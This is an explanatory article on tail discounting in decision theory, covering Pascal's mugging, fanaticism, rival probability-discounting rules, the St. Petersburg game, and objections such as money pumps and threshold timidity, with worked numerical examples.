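# Tail discounting: ignoring the most extreme outcomes when probabilities are tiny

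## Why discount small probabilities, and why the simplest rules fail

Tail discounting is a rule for choosing between options with uncertain results. Someone who follows it ranks each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end, except to break ties. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) formulated and named the rule in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Kosonen (2022) compared it in detail with its rivals in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. All three philosophers think it is better than older ways of ignoring small probabilities but has serious faults. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024), the journal version of one chapter of the thesis, concludes that a trader could exploit anyone who discounts small probabilities.

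Tail discounting belongs to a family of views called probability discounting, on which an agent should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, or at most as tie-breakers. The reasons for doing this are easier to see if we start with a theory that counts every probability, however small.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Decision theorists describe an option as a prospect, meaning a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how good or preferable it is. The expected utility of a prospect X is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes o, each multiplied by its probability:

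EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

On the standard theory, a rational agent chooses the prospect with the highest expected utility. This often seems right. *Expected Value Fanaticism* (Kosonen, 2025) describes one charity that saves a life for certain and another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. The second saves ten lives in expectation, and many people would give to it. But a charity with one chance in 10²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people also saves ten lives in expectation, so the theory ranks it above the certain rescue by the same margin.

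Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presents the difficulty as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun meets Pascal, who maximizes expected utility, measures utility in happy days of life, and sets no upper limit on it. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. The mugger says he is an operator from the Seventh Dimension and promises to use magic to repay Pascal if he hands over the wallet. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. That offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over. Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people if refused.

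One natural reply is that a bigger promise deserves less belief. Pascal reasons this way about money when he gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning ten times the wallet's contents and a much lower chance of returning 20,000 livres. The philosopher Peter Baumann has argued that the probability should fall faster than the promised utility rises. This may answer the mugger's argument, but it doesn't help with the charities, where the probabilities are given.

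Fanaticism is the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough finite good. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness, and they show that it follows from maximizing expected utility if utility has no upper bound. For a sure good of utility u and any probability p above zero, some outcome has a utility U greater than u/p, because utility is unbounded. A chance p of that outcome has expected utility p × U, which is greater than u, so the gamble is better than the sure good.

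Fanaticism does not depend on expected utility theory, however. In another case from Beckstead and Thomas, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years with probability 0.999, then for one good for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an obvious improvement, since it multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10 to the power of 50,000 years but has a probability of less than one in 10²¹ of working, and its owner dies that night. Anyone who thinks every swap is an improvement, and who accepts that "better than" is transitive (if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z), has to rank the last ticket above the first. Avoiding this conclusion requires either denying transitivity or refusing some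 swap no matter how much it adds to the payoff, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity.

A ceiling on utility would justify refusing a gamble that offers a tiny chance of a huge payoff, since increasing a payoff already near the ceiling adds little utility. But it is hard to believe that further years of suffering stop making things worse, and total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, has no ceiling at all. Many of the odd conclusions would also remain if the ceiling were very high. Probability discounting changes how we treat probabilities instead of changing utilities.

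### Bernoulli's proposal and the threshold

In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed a version of what became the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and receives $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so every possible value of n adds one dollar to the expected payoff, and the sum is infinite. Yet Bernoulli observed that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered that extra money matters less the more a person has. This is true, but the puzzle returns if the prize is something whose value doesn't diminish this way, such as (perhaps) days of life. Nicolaus instead argued that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

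The philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have recently revived the proposal to discount very small probabilities to zero. Monton holds that a rational agent must do this, while Smith holds only that a rational agent may. Both views need a discounting threshold, t, below which a probability counts as negligible, and the suggested values differ greatly.

The naturalist Buffon set t at 1 in 10,000. Hey and colleagues (2010) trace the figure to his mortality tables, which gave a 56-year-old man roughly that chance of dying on any given day, a risk that such men do not fear. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row. All three thresholds are high enough to reject the mugger's offer, but Monton's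 only narrowly, because Pascal's credence that the man has magic powers at all, one in a quadrillion, is above it.

Monton thinks no single threshold is correct. Kosonen, interviewed in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, describes Monton's threshold as subjective within reason, and Smith allows the threshold to vary from one situation to another. This flexibility may be acceptable for a person's own gambles, but Kosonen notes that it is harder to accept in ethics, where the question is which prospect really is better. A threshold also doesn't make an agent cautious in the ordinary sense. An agent with Buffon's threshold and unbounded utility would still accept more than 9,000 of the devil's swaps, leaving about one chance in 10,000 of surviving the night.

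### Ignoring unlikely outcomes

A rule for discounting small probabilities must specify both a threshold and what the threshold applies to. Kosonen sorts the candidate rules by whether they ignore unlikely outcomes, unlikely states of the world, or the extremes of a prospect.

Naive discounting ignores each outcome whose own probability is below t. The agent assumes that one of the remaining outcomes will occur, scales up their probabilities to add up to one, and maximizes expected utility. In the St. Petersburg game, if utility equals money, Buffon's threshold removes every result that takes 14 flips or more and makes the game worth about $13, while Monton's makes it worth about $50. Both values seem more reasonable than the infinite value the game has without discounting.

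The rule's first fault is what Kosonen calls the outcome individuation problem. Any outcome described in enough detail has a negligible probability. Suppose the devil offers ten years of happy life with probability 1/2. If "ten happy years" is a single outcome, the offer is excellent. But those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below t, and an agent who treats them as separate outcomes will regard the offer as worthless.

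The obvious repair is to count two outcomes as the same whenever they have the same utility. This deals with many cases, but some prospects spread their probability over so many levels of utility that each level falls below the threshold t. Lowering the threshold can help with some of these prospects, but not with an ideal dart thrown at a board on which every point yields a different utility, since the probability of hitting any particular point is zero. Such prospects may be rare in practice, but Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any procedure for separating the small probabilities an agent should ignore from those that matter leads either to fanatical verdicts of its own or to circular preferences.

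The second fault can arise with only two states. Suppose prospect A pays $1,000,000 in a state whose probability is below t and nothing otherwise, while prospect B pays nothing in either state. An agent who discounts naively ignores the million dollars and is indifferent between A and B. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that a prospect is better if it does at least as well in every state and better in some possible state. It is hard to think of a more secure principle of choice, since the point of comparing prospects is to get better outcomes, and A can turn out better than B but never worse.

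Monton replies that expected utility theory breaks the same principle. An outcome in a possible state of probability zero, such as the dart hitting one exact point, adds nothing to expected utility, so the theory doesn't rank a prospect higher for being better only in that state. The parallel is only partial, because in the case of A and B the chance of a million dollars is greater than zero, and expected utility theory ranks the two correctly. Monton also suggests adding dominance to the rule as a separate test. Beckstead and Thomas object that this doesn't help when one prospect almost dominates another.

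Lexical discounting is a more systematic repair. The agent first compares prospects as in naive discounting and, if they tie, compares their ordinary expected utilities, counting every outcome. The agent now prefers a small chance of $1,000,000 to getting nothing. But the second step applies only to ties, and Kosonen constructs an example in which discounting itself prevents a tie. The example uses a threshold of 0.03, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple, and assumes that utility equals money.

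| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is the same as A except that it pays $100 instead of $10 in state 2, so B dominates A. A gives $10 with probability 0.50 and $100 with probability 0.01. The agent ignores the $100 because its probability is below the threshold, so A's discounted value is 10 × 0.50/0.99, or about 5.05. B gives $10 with probability 0.49 and $100 with probability 0.02. The probability of $100 is still below the threshold, so B's discounted value is 10 × 0.49/0.98, or 5. Lexical discounting therefore ranks A above B.

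The rule fails here because the improvement in state 2 moved 0.01 of probability from an outcome that the rule counts to one that it ignores. A smaller threshold t would not help, because we can replace 0.01 with any positive number ε for which 2ε is below t, and give states 1 and 4 a probability of 0.5 − ε each. B's discounted value is still 5, while A's is 5/(1 − ε), which is greater than 5.

### Ignoring unlikely states

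State discounting ignores states of the world, rather than outcomes, when their probability is below t, and again uses them to break ties. In the table, this removes states 2 and 3 for both prospects, so A and B tie at 5, and B wins the tie-break on ordinary expected utility, 6.9 to 6. The approach also fits the idea that one may disregard a negligible chance of making any difference. But states, like outcomes, can be divided as finely as one likes, so the agent needs a way to group them. Kosonen groups circumstances together when each option under comparison has the same utility in all of them. The rule has three versions, which differ in which options they compare when grouping states.

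Pairwise state discounting compares two prospects at a time and redefines the states for each pair. It violates acyclicity, the principle that a ranking must not run in a circle. Suppose a machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, and t is 0.02. Prospect A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise.

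- A beats B. Numbers 1 and 2 form one state with probability 0.02, which is not below the threshold, so A is worth $20 against $10.
- B beats C. Number 1 is a state of its own with probability 0.01, and without it B pays $10 and C pays $1.
- C beats A. Numbers 1 and 2 are now separate states, because C pays differently on them. Both drop out, leaving $1 against nothing.

An agent who must choose among all three has no best option.

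Set-dependent state discounting defines the states once for the whole menu of options. When A, B and C are all available, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, each negligible, and B is chosen. Without C, A beats B, as before. Removing C, which nobody was going to choose, therefore reverses the choice between A and B. This violates contraction consistency, which requires that an option permissible in a larger menu remain permissible in any smaller menu that contains it.

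Both of these versions also violate stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. It resembles statewise dominance but depends only on probabilities, not on which state produces which result. Kosonen uses two separate coins to settle A and B from the table, with the $100 prize for a coin that lands on its edge. Both prospects still give a 0.51 chance of at least $10, and B still gives twice A's chance of $100. But every state in which either coin lands on its edge is now negligible, and once those states are removed, A is worth about 5.05 and B is worth 5.

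Baseline state discounting avoids the circles by comparing each prospect separately with a fixed alternative, doing nothing. But it fails in the same way as lexical discounting. In the original choice between A and B, with the threshold back at 0.03, A pays $10 and B pays $100 if the machine picks number 50. The rule counts the $10 because number 50 belongs to a large state under A, but ignores the $100 because it belongs to a small state under B. It therefore ranks A above B again, which violates statewise dominance.

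| Rule | What it ignores | What it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting | Outcomes with probability below t | Statewise dominance |
| Lexical discounting | The same outcomes, except in ties | Statewise dominance |
| Pairwise state discounting | Unlikely states, drawn for each pair of options | Acyclicity, stochastic dominance |
| Set-dependent state discounting | Unlikely states, drawn for the whole menu | Contraction consistency, stochastic dominance |
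| Baseline state discounting | Unlikely states, drawn against doing nothing | Statewise dominance |

Whenever the figures 5.05 and 5 appear, the agent has ignored a 0.01 chance of the best result from A and a 0.02 chance from B, so B's extra chance of $100 counts against B. Tail discounting instead removes the same amount of probability from every prospect.

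## How tail discounting works and why it respects dominance

Beckstead and Thomas introduced tail discounting in a September 2020 working paper as a refined version of the older proposals. Their rule treats outcomes as negligible because they are unusually good or bad for the prospect in question, rather than because they are unlikely. An outcome is in a prospect's left tail if the probability of an outcome at least as bad is below the threshold t, and in its right tail if the probability of an outcome at least as good is below t. Every other outcome is normal.

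An outcome can therefore be very unlikely and still be normal. Suppose a coin toss pays $10 for heads, nothing for tails and $5 if the coin lands on its edge. The $5 is normal however rarely the coin lands on its edge, because the chances of doing better and of doing worse are each almost 50%. The same sum can also be normal in one prospect and extreme in another. The $10 prize is normal here, but it would be extreme in a lottery that paid $10 once in a million draws and otherwise nothing.

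The philosopher Lara Buchak had already raised the similar idea of giving extreme outcomes no weight at all when discussing the St. Petersburg game in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Beckstead and Thomas note that she did not endorse it. Zero weight would violate dominance in the same way as naive discounting, so Beckstead and Thomas give the extremes just enough weight to break ties.

### The rule step by step

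Kosonen states the rule more formally. To evaluate a prospect, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Order the possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Remove probability t from the bottom of the list and probability t from the top. If an outcome straddles a cut, remove only enough of its probability to bring the total to t.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2t, so that they add up to one.
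4. Calculate the expected utility of what remains. We can call this the trimmed value.

The prospect with the higher trimmed value is better. If two prospects tie, the one with the higher ordinary expected utility is better.

Prospects A and B, which defeated lexical discounting, show the procedure at work. The threshold is again 0.03 and utility again equals money.

| | Chance of $0 | Chance of $10 | Chance of $100 |
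|---|---|---|---|
| A before trimming | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| A after trimming | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0 |
| B before trimming | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| B after trimming | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0 |

Trimming the bottom tail reduces each prospect's chance of $0 by 0.03. Trimming the top tail removes A's 0.01 chance of $100 and reduces its chance of $10 by 0.02, while it removes B's 0.02 chance of $100 and reduces its chance of $10 by 0.01. The remaining outcomes and probabilities are the same for both, so each has a trimmed value of 0.48/0.94 × 10, or about 5.1. B then wins the tie-breaker because its expected utility is 6.9, compared with 6 for A.

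The rule must split the straddling outcome to respect dominance. If the agent removed only outcomes that lie entirely within a tail, A would lose 0.01 of probability and B would lose 0.02. Their values would again be 5.05 and 5, so the agent would prefer A even though B dominates it. Beckstead and Thomas give a simple version of their rule without splitting, but add in a note that outcomes on the edge should count partly as extreme.

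They also break ties slightly differently, by comparing the expected values of the tails alone, which are 20 for A and 35 for B. The two tie-breakers always agree when the expectations are finite, because prospects with the same average in the middle can differ in their overall average only through their tails.

The rule also avoids the circular rankings of pairwise state discounting, because each prospect's trimmed value and expected utility don't depend on the other options. In the earlier example of the machine that picks a number from 1 to 100, with t at 0.02, the trimmed values of A, B and C are $0, $10 and $1. The order from best to worst is therefore B, C, A, whichever other options are available.

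### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, the chance of winning at least 2ⁿ dollars is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If the threshold t is 0.001, a prize of $1,024 is normal, because the chance of winning at least that much is 1 in 512. A prize of $2,048 is extreme, because the chance of winning at least that much is 1 in 1,024, just below the threshold.

Each of the ten normal prizes, from $2 to $1,024, adds $1 to the expectation, for a total of $10. Taking 0.001 of probability from the $2 prize subtracts $0.002. The prizes above $1,024 have a total probability slightly below the 0.001 to be removed from the top, so the agent also takes about 0.000023 from the chance of $1,024, which subtracts another $0.024. Dividing the remaining $9.974 by 0.998 gives a trimmed value of about $9.99.

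Halving the threshold t adds only about a dollar to the game's value. The game is worth about $13 at Buffon's threshold and about $51 at Monton's, close to the values that naive discounting gives.

### Why finer descriptions make no difference

Tail discounting always keeps 1 − 2t of the probability, so it can't make a good offer worthless when the agent describes its outcomes in enough detail, as naive discounting could. For example, the devil's offer of ten happy years with probability 1/2 has a trimmed value of five years at any threshold below 1/2, because the two cuts remove equal amounts of probability from the outcome with ten years and the outcome with none.

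The ten years could instead be divided into a million variants, each with a negligible probability. If all the variants are equally good, they occupy the same part of the ordered list as before, and the trimmed value does not change. If some are slightly better than others, the trimmed value changes by at most the largest difference between them.

Tail discounting works even when every outcome has probability zero. Beckstead and Thomas describe a prospect of x years of happy life, where x is a random real number between 0 and 1. Tail discounting ignores equal shares of the shortest and longest lives, so it values the prospect at half a year.

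### Why the rule respects dominance

Kosonen shows that tail discounting handles the earlier counterexamples correctly, and Beckstead and Thomas derive dominance from the rule's relation to another theory of risk. A more direct argument, which comes from neither work, uses the quantile function. Wilkinson applies this function in *The unexpected value of the future* to prospects whose expected value is infinite or undefined.

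Imagine laying out a prospect's outcomes from worst to best along a line from 0 to 1, and giving each outcome a length equal to its probability. The quantile function Q(p) is the utility at point p on this line, so Q(0.5) is the median. For prospect A, Q is 0 up to point 0.49, then 10 up to 0.99, then 100. For B, the only difference is that the 100 begins at 0.98. Ordinary expected utility is the average height of Q over the whole line, and the trimmed value T is its average height between t and 1 − t:

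T(X) = 1/(1 − 2t) × ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from t to 1 − t

If X stochastically dominates Y, X gives at least as high a chance as Y of reaching any given level of utility, so X's quantile is at least as high as Y's at every point on the line. X's average between t and 1 − t therefore cannot be lower than Y's, because both averages cover the same stretch. Lexical discounting doesn't guarantee this, because it can average the two prospects over different stretches. It averages A from 0 to 0.99 but B from 0 to 0.98.

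Suppose X stochastically dominates Y, so that X's quantiles are never lower than Y's. If they are higher over some stretch between t and 1 − t, X has the higher trimmed value and the agent prefers it. Otherwise X's advantage lies entirely in the tails, the trimmed values tie, and the agent compares averages over all quantiles, which are the expected utilities. Because X dominates Y, it has a higher chance of reaching some level of utility. If the difference is 0.01, X reaches that level and Y does not over a stretch of quantiles of length 0.01. Since X is nowhere lower, its expected utility is higher, provided both expectations are finite.

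Because tail discounting respects stochastic dominance, it also respects statewise dominance in almost every case. A prospect that statewise dominates another also stochastically dominates it, unless it is better only in states of probability zero. Expected utility theory has the same exception.

### Where the tie-breaker fails

Tail discounting can violate dominance when expectations are infinite. Beckstead and Thomas introduce the rule for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, all with finite payoffs, so their expectations are always finite. The St. Petersburg game has an infinite expectation. Suppose a casino offers an improved version that doubles every prize above $1,024. The new game is never worse and sometimes better, but with t at 0.001 the improvement lies entirely in the right tail. The trimmed values are equal and both expectations are infinite, so tail discounting ranks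 the two games as equally good, which violates both dominance principles.

This failure occurs only when the improvement is confined to the tails. The Petrograd game pays one dollar more than the St. Petersburg game on every sequence of flips. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes the game to the philosopher Mark Colyvan. Expected utility theory cannot rank the Petrograd game higher, because both games have infinite expectations. Tail discounting can, because the extra dollar raises every quantile, and therefore the trimmed value, by one dollar.

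Undefined expectations cause similar trouble. In the Pasadena game, a player again flips a coin until it lands heads, winning 2ⁿ/n if the number of flips n is odd and losing 2ⁿ/n if it is even. The sum of the probability-weighted outcomes depends on the order in which they are added, so the game has no expected value. Its trimmed value is well defined because only finitely many outcomes are normal. But if someone doubles the prize for a first head on the 101st flip, the trimmed value stays the same at any ordinary threshold, and the tie-breaker can't rank the improved game higher because neither game has an expected value.

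Wilkinson also trims both ends of the quantile function to deal with such games, but he wants every outcome to count in the end. He therefore lets the trimmed slices shrink towards zero and takes the limit of the resulting values, whereas tail discounting keeps the slices at size t. On Wilkinson's method, the value of the St. Petersburg game grows without bound as the slices shrink, which is the result a tail discounter wants to avoid.

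Relative expectation theory, which Wilkinson also discusses, could repair the rule. It compares two prospects by subtracting one's quantile function from the other's and averaging the difference. Subtracting a dominated prospect's function from the dominant one's never gives a negative difference, so the dominant prospect ranks higher even if neither has a finite expectation. Using this comparison as the tie-breaker would rank the improved casino game and the improved Pasadena game correctly. However, neither Kosonen nor Beckstead and Thomas include it in their definitions of the rule, and it would still leave some other pairs of prospects unranked.

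### The link to risk-weighted expected utility

Beckstead and Thomas derive dominance from risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Buchak developed to represent attitudes to risk. An agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The weighting function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of gaining $100 gets a weight of 1/4 and is worth $25, so the agent is averse to risk.

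This kind of risk aversion doesn't by itself prevent fanaticism. Under r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance has a weight of one in a trillion, but a large enough payoff still outweighs any sure good. Tail discounting needs a more extreme r, one that is almost flat at 0 for probabilities up to t, rises in a straight line between t and 1 − t, and is almost flat at 1 above that. An improvement therefore counts for almost nothing if the agent has less than a t chance of reaching it, and counts as almost certain if the agent has less than a t chance of missing it.

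"Almost" here means an infinitesimal amount, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. On this formulation, the values of A and B are:

A = 10 × r(0.51) + 90 × r(0.01)

B = 10 × r(0.51) + 90 × r(0.02)

The first terms are equal, at about 5.1. The second terms are infinitesimal, but B's is twice A's, so B is better. If r were exactly flat near zero, as in the suggestion Buchak did not endorse, both second terms would be zero and the agent would be indifferent.

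Because r is always increasing, Beckstead and Thomas conclude that tail discounting satisfies dominance and the other main axioms of the risk-weighted theory. Its defenders can therefore use some of Buchak's arguments. But tail discounting lacks some of the risk-weighted theory's intuitive appeal, because a moderately risk-averse person has no obvious reason to adopt a function with sharp corners at t and 1 − t. Beckstead and Thomas allow that a smoother curve might be more natural, but they think their objections to the view would still apply. The risk-weighted theory does not satisfy independence, which is a principle of ordinary expected utility.

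### Replacing the extremes instead of removing them

Kosonen compares tail discounting with a similar method called stochastic discounting. In its absolutist version, the agent starts at a neutral utility of zero and adds each step up in utility, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much, until this chance falls below t. The agent treats negative utilities the same way, working down from zero. This replaces the extreme values with the last non-negligible one. A and B both get 0.51 × 10, or 5.1, and the same tie-breaker picks B. In the St. Petersburg game with t at 0.001, every prize above $1,024 counts as $1,024. Together these larger prizes add $1 to the $10 from prizes up to $1,024, so the game is worth $11.

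Replacing stochastic discounting with tail discounting makes a larger difference near the threshold. Let t be 0.03, and consider a prospect that pays $10 with probability 0.04 and otherwise nothing. Under stochastic discounting, the prospect is worth its full expected value of $0.40. Tail discounting removes 0.03 of the 0.04 probability of winning, which leaves the prospect worth about $0.11. As the chance of winning falls to 0.03, the prospect's value under tail discounting declines smoothly to zero, while its value under stochastic discounting declines to $0.30 and then drops suddenly to zero.

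Absolutist stochastic discounting also needs an objective neutral point, and its verdicts can depend on where that point lies. One of Kosonen's examples, with t at 0.02, compares a sure gain of $1 with a gamble that loses $1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise gains $10. An agent who starts with nothing ignores the loss, values the gamble at $9.90 and prefers it. An agent who starts with $2,000 counts the loss, because she is certain to end up with at least $1,000, which is still positive. She values the gamble at about $2,000 and the sure gain at $2,001, so she refuses the gamble. Under tail discounting, both agents prefer the gamble, because adding the same amount to every outcome raises each option's value after trimming by that amount.

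The philosopher Alexander Pruss combines features of both rules in *How to discount small probabilities* (2022). He considers a lottery that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 to some large N, with each result too unlikely to count. The lottery is clearly worth playing, but ignoring every unlikely result leaves no results to evaluate. Pruss instead divides a total probability allowance ε equally between the two ends and replaces the values beyond each cut with the value at the cut. He calls this trimming, although statisticians usually call it winsorizing and use "trimming" for removing the values.

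| Rule | Treatment of extremes | Neutral point | A and B, 0.03 at each end | St. Petersburg game, 0.001 at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail discounting | Removes them | Not needed | About 5.11 each, then B | About $9.99 |
| Absolutist stochastic discounting | Replaces them | Needed | 5.10 each, then B | $11 |
| Pruss's trimming | Replaces them | Not needed | 5.10 each, a tie | $11 |

Pruss's procedure has no tie-breaker, so it leaves the agent indifferent between A and B even though B dominates A. Breaking ties by comparing ordinary expected utilities would fix this.

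Pruss also responds to what he considers the biggest objection to discounting small probabilities, which is that they can add up. Suppose an agent gets 10,000 independent offers, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of an enormous benefit. With a threshold of 0.001, the agent would refuse each offer on its own, although accepting them all would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Pruss suggests applying the procedure to whole policies instead of single decisions. The chance of success from accepting every offer is then too large for the cuts at each end to remove.

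## What tail discounting costs

Tail discounting conflicts with Independence, one of the axioms from which expected utility theory follows. If an agent mixes a gamble with something safe, every outcome of the gamble becomes less likely, and a loss that tail discounting counted before may now fall in the tail it ignores.

### Breaking Independence

Independence states that if X is better than Y, then mixing each with the same third prospect in the same proportion preserves that order. The idea behind it is that what a possible result adds to a prospect's value doesn't depend on what else might have happened. Kosonen gives a counterexample with a threshold of 0.01 and three prospects, again assuming that utility equals money:

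- A gives $0 for sure.
- B gives an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1,000,000.
- C gives $1 for sure.

Tail discounting ranks A far above B, because trimming 0.01 from each end of B still leaves an even chance of the loss. We then mix each of them with C, giving C a probability of 0.98.

| Probability | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| B mixture | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |

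The A mixture has a 0.02 chance of paying nothing. Trimming removes only half of that chance, so the trimmed value is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. In the B mixture, trimming removes the whole chance of the loss. Only the $1 outcomes remain, so the trimmed value is 1. The agent therefore prefers the B mixture, although she prefers A to B. The size of the loss doesn't affect the calculation, so she would make the same choice even if the loss were a trillion dollars.

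B can also be much worse than an even gamble. Suppose B loses the million in ten cases out of eleven, and C has a probability of 0.989. The B mixture is unchanged, and the A mixture rises only to about 0.999, so the agent still prefers the B mixture.

A lower threshold doesn't remove the problem. For any small t, we can give C a probability of 1 − 2t, and the A mixture's trimmed value is then (1 − 3t)/(1 − 2t), which is less than 1. The two mixtures differ only in two cases. B loses a million dollars in one and gains a dollar in the other. The rule ignores the loss and ranks the B mixture higher because of the gain. A defender might say that a loss with a chance of one in 2 quadrillion is too unlikely to matter, but the gain is equally unlikely.

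Tail discounting also violates Continuity, another axiom of expected utility theory. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, Continuity implies that X mixed with a small enough chance of Z is still better than Y. Suppose X and Y differ only within the ignored top slice, so X beats Y only on the tie-breaker, and Z pays nothing. Any chance of Z, however small, then lowers X's trimmed value and puts the mixture below Y. Kosonen finds this less worrying, partly because someone who tried to exploit it would have only a negligible chance of collecting any money.

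### The money pump

Violating Independence can lead an agent to pay for something she could have kept for free. Kosonen adapts a sequence of trades from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. The agent starts with the B mixture. A machine will give her C with probability 0.98 and otherwise B. Before it runs, a trader offers to leave her alone for a small fee, say half a cent. If she declines and the machine selects B, he will let her swap B for A at no charge. The argument then runs as follows:

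1. The agent prefers A to B, so she would accept the swap.
2. She reasons by backward induction, which means that she predicts her later choices and takes them into account now. She sees that declining the first offer would leave her with the A mixture.
3. She prefers the B mixture to the A mixture, even after paying half a cent for it (0.995 against 0.990). She therefore pays.
4. By declining both offers she could have had the B mixture for free. Paying leaves her half a cent worse off, whatever the machine and the gamble do.
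5. Preferences that lead an agent into a sure loss of this kind are irrational.

The sum is small only because the stakes are small. If we raise the prizes from $1 to $1 million and the loss to $1 billion, she will pay up to about $10,000.

One reply is that the B mixture was never really available, since the agent knew she would swap B for A. Kosonen answers that the argument tests the agent's preferences. She could have kept the mixture for free if her preferences had been different, so the fact that her actual preferences left her no choice is no defence of them.

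The agent could instead stop looking ahead and choose whatever seems best at each step. She would then decline the fee and lose nothing to this trader. But another trader could start her with the A mixture and sell her the B mixture for half a cent. If the machine then selected B, the trader could charge her again to swap it for A, and she would have paid twice to get back what she started with.

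A more respectable policy is resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and keeps to it unless something unexpected happens. A resolute agent plans to decline both offers, so nobody can exploit her. This works well enough when only gains are at stake. An agent with a threshold of 0.01 prefers an even chance of $1,000 to a sure $10, but reverses her preference if each is available only with probability 0.015, because the chance of $1,000 is then 0.0075, below her threshold. Being resolute here might mean keeping a sure $10, which is not a bad outcome. In the case of A and B, however, she must keep a gamble that has an even chance of losing a million dollars and can win her only a dollar, even though she could give it up and lose nothing. Defenders of resolute choice may answer that a plan can justify acts that would be foolish on their own. Kosonen thinks no plan could justify this act,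 since the loss can be as large as we like and almost certain.

A narrower policy forbids the agent only from paying more for a plan than she needs to. Under this policy she declines the fee, but then she swaps B for A and ends up with the A mixture, which she likes less than the B mixture at half a cent. And if the trader changes the probabilities in his offer very slightly, she can no longer get exactly the same plan for less, so the policy doesn't apply and she pays.

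Kosonen's main objection doesn't depend on exploitation. Suppose there is no fee, and before the machine runs, the agent can bind herself to keep B if it comes up. Under tail discounting, she should do so, because this gives her the B mixture instead of the A mixture. She would give up the free chance to see what the machine selects before choosing, in order to commit to a terrible gamble.

Kosonen acknowledges in a footnote that this may beg the question, because calling it irrational to lock in B is, in this setting, the same as calling it irrational to prefer the B mixture. The complaint seems fair, but it doesn't help the tail discounter much, because she now has to defend that preference directly and explain why a tiny chance of a dollar should count when an equal chance of losing a million doesn't.

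A tail discounter can at least point out that fanatics face a money pump too, devised by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. Suppose a fanatic, who maximizes expected utility with an unbounded utility function, holds a ticket for the Petrograd game. Once she knows her prize, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a fresh St. Petersburg game, because any finite prize is worth less to her than a game with infinite expected utility. She foresees this and pays $50 in advance to avoid the offer, although she could have kept her ticket for free. A tail discounter escapes this pump because she values the St. Petersburg game at a modest sum and would keep a large prize. But the fanatic's pump requires a game with infinitely many possible prizes, while the tail discounter's requires only three. Expected utility theory with bounded utility avoids both pumps.

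### Timidity near the threshold

Tail discounting avoids fanaticism by being timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, which means that someone who follows it will at some point refuse the devil's swaps. It is less timid than bounded utility when probabilities are moderate. Suppose a coin toss gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails, and someone offers to raise the happy years to 10⁸⁰ in exchange for one more second of misery. Almost anyone would accept, and so would someone who follows tail discounting. Someone with bounded utility would refuse if 10¹⁰ years were already close enough to the ceiling on utility.

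Close to the threshold, the rule is much more extreme than other timid theories. Beckstead and Thomas call this fault threshold timidity. A payoff with a probability below the threshold is never better than one with a probability above it, however much larger the first payoff is and however close the probabilities are. With the threshold t at 0.01, a 0.0101 chance of saving one life has a trimmed value of about 0.0001 lives, while a 0.0099 chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives has a trimmed value of zero. The rule prefers the first chance because any positive value beats zero, even though the trimmed value falls smoothly as the probability approaches t.

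Another of their cases, with the numbers adapted to this threshold, involves a raffle with a 0.0101 chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to improve the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. The improved machine would have a 0.009999 chance of saving 10,000 lives, but tail discounting ignores all of that chance. The only difference left is a 0.0001 chance of saving 999 lives instead of 1,000, so tail discounting rejects the improvement.

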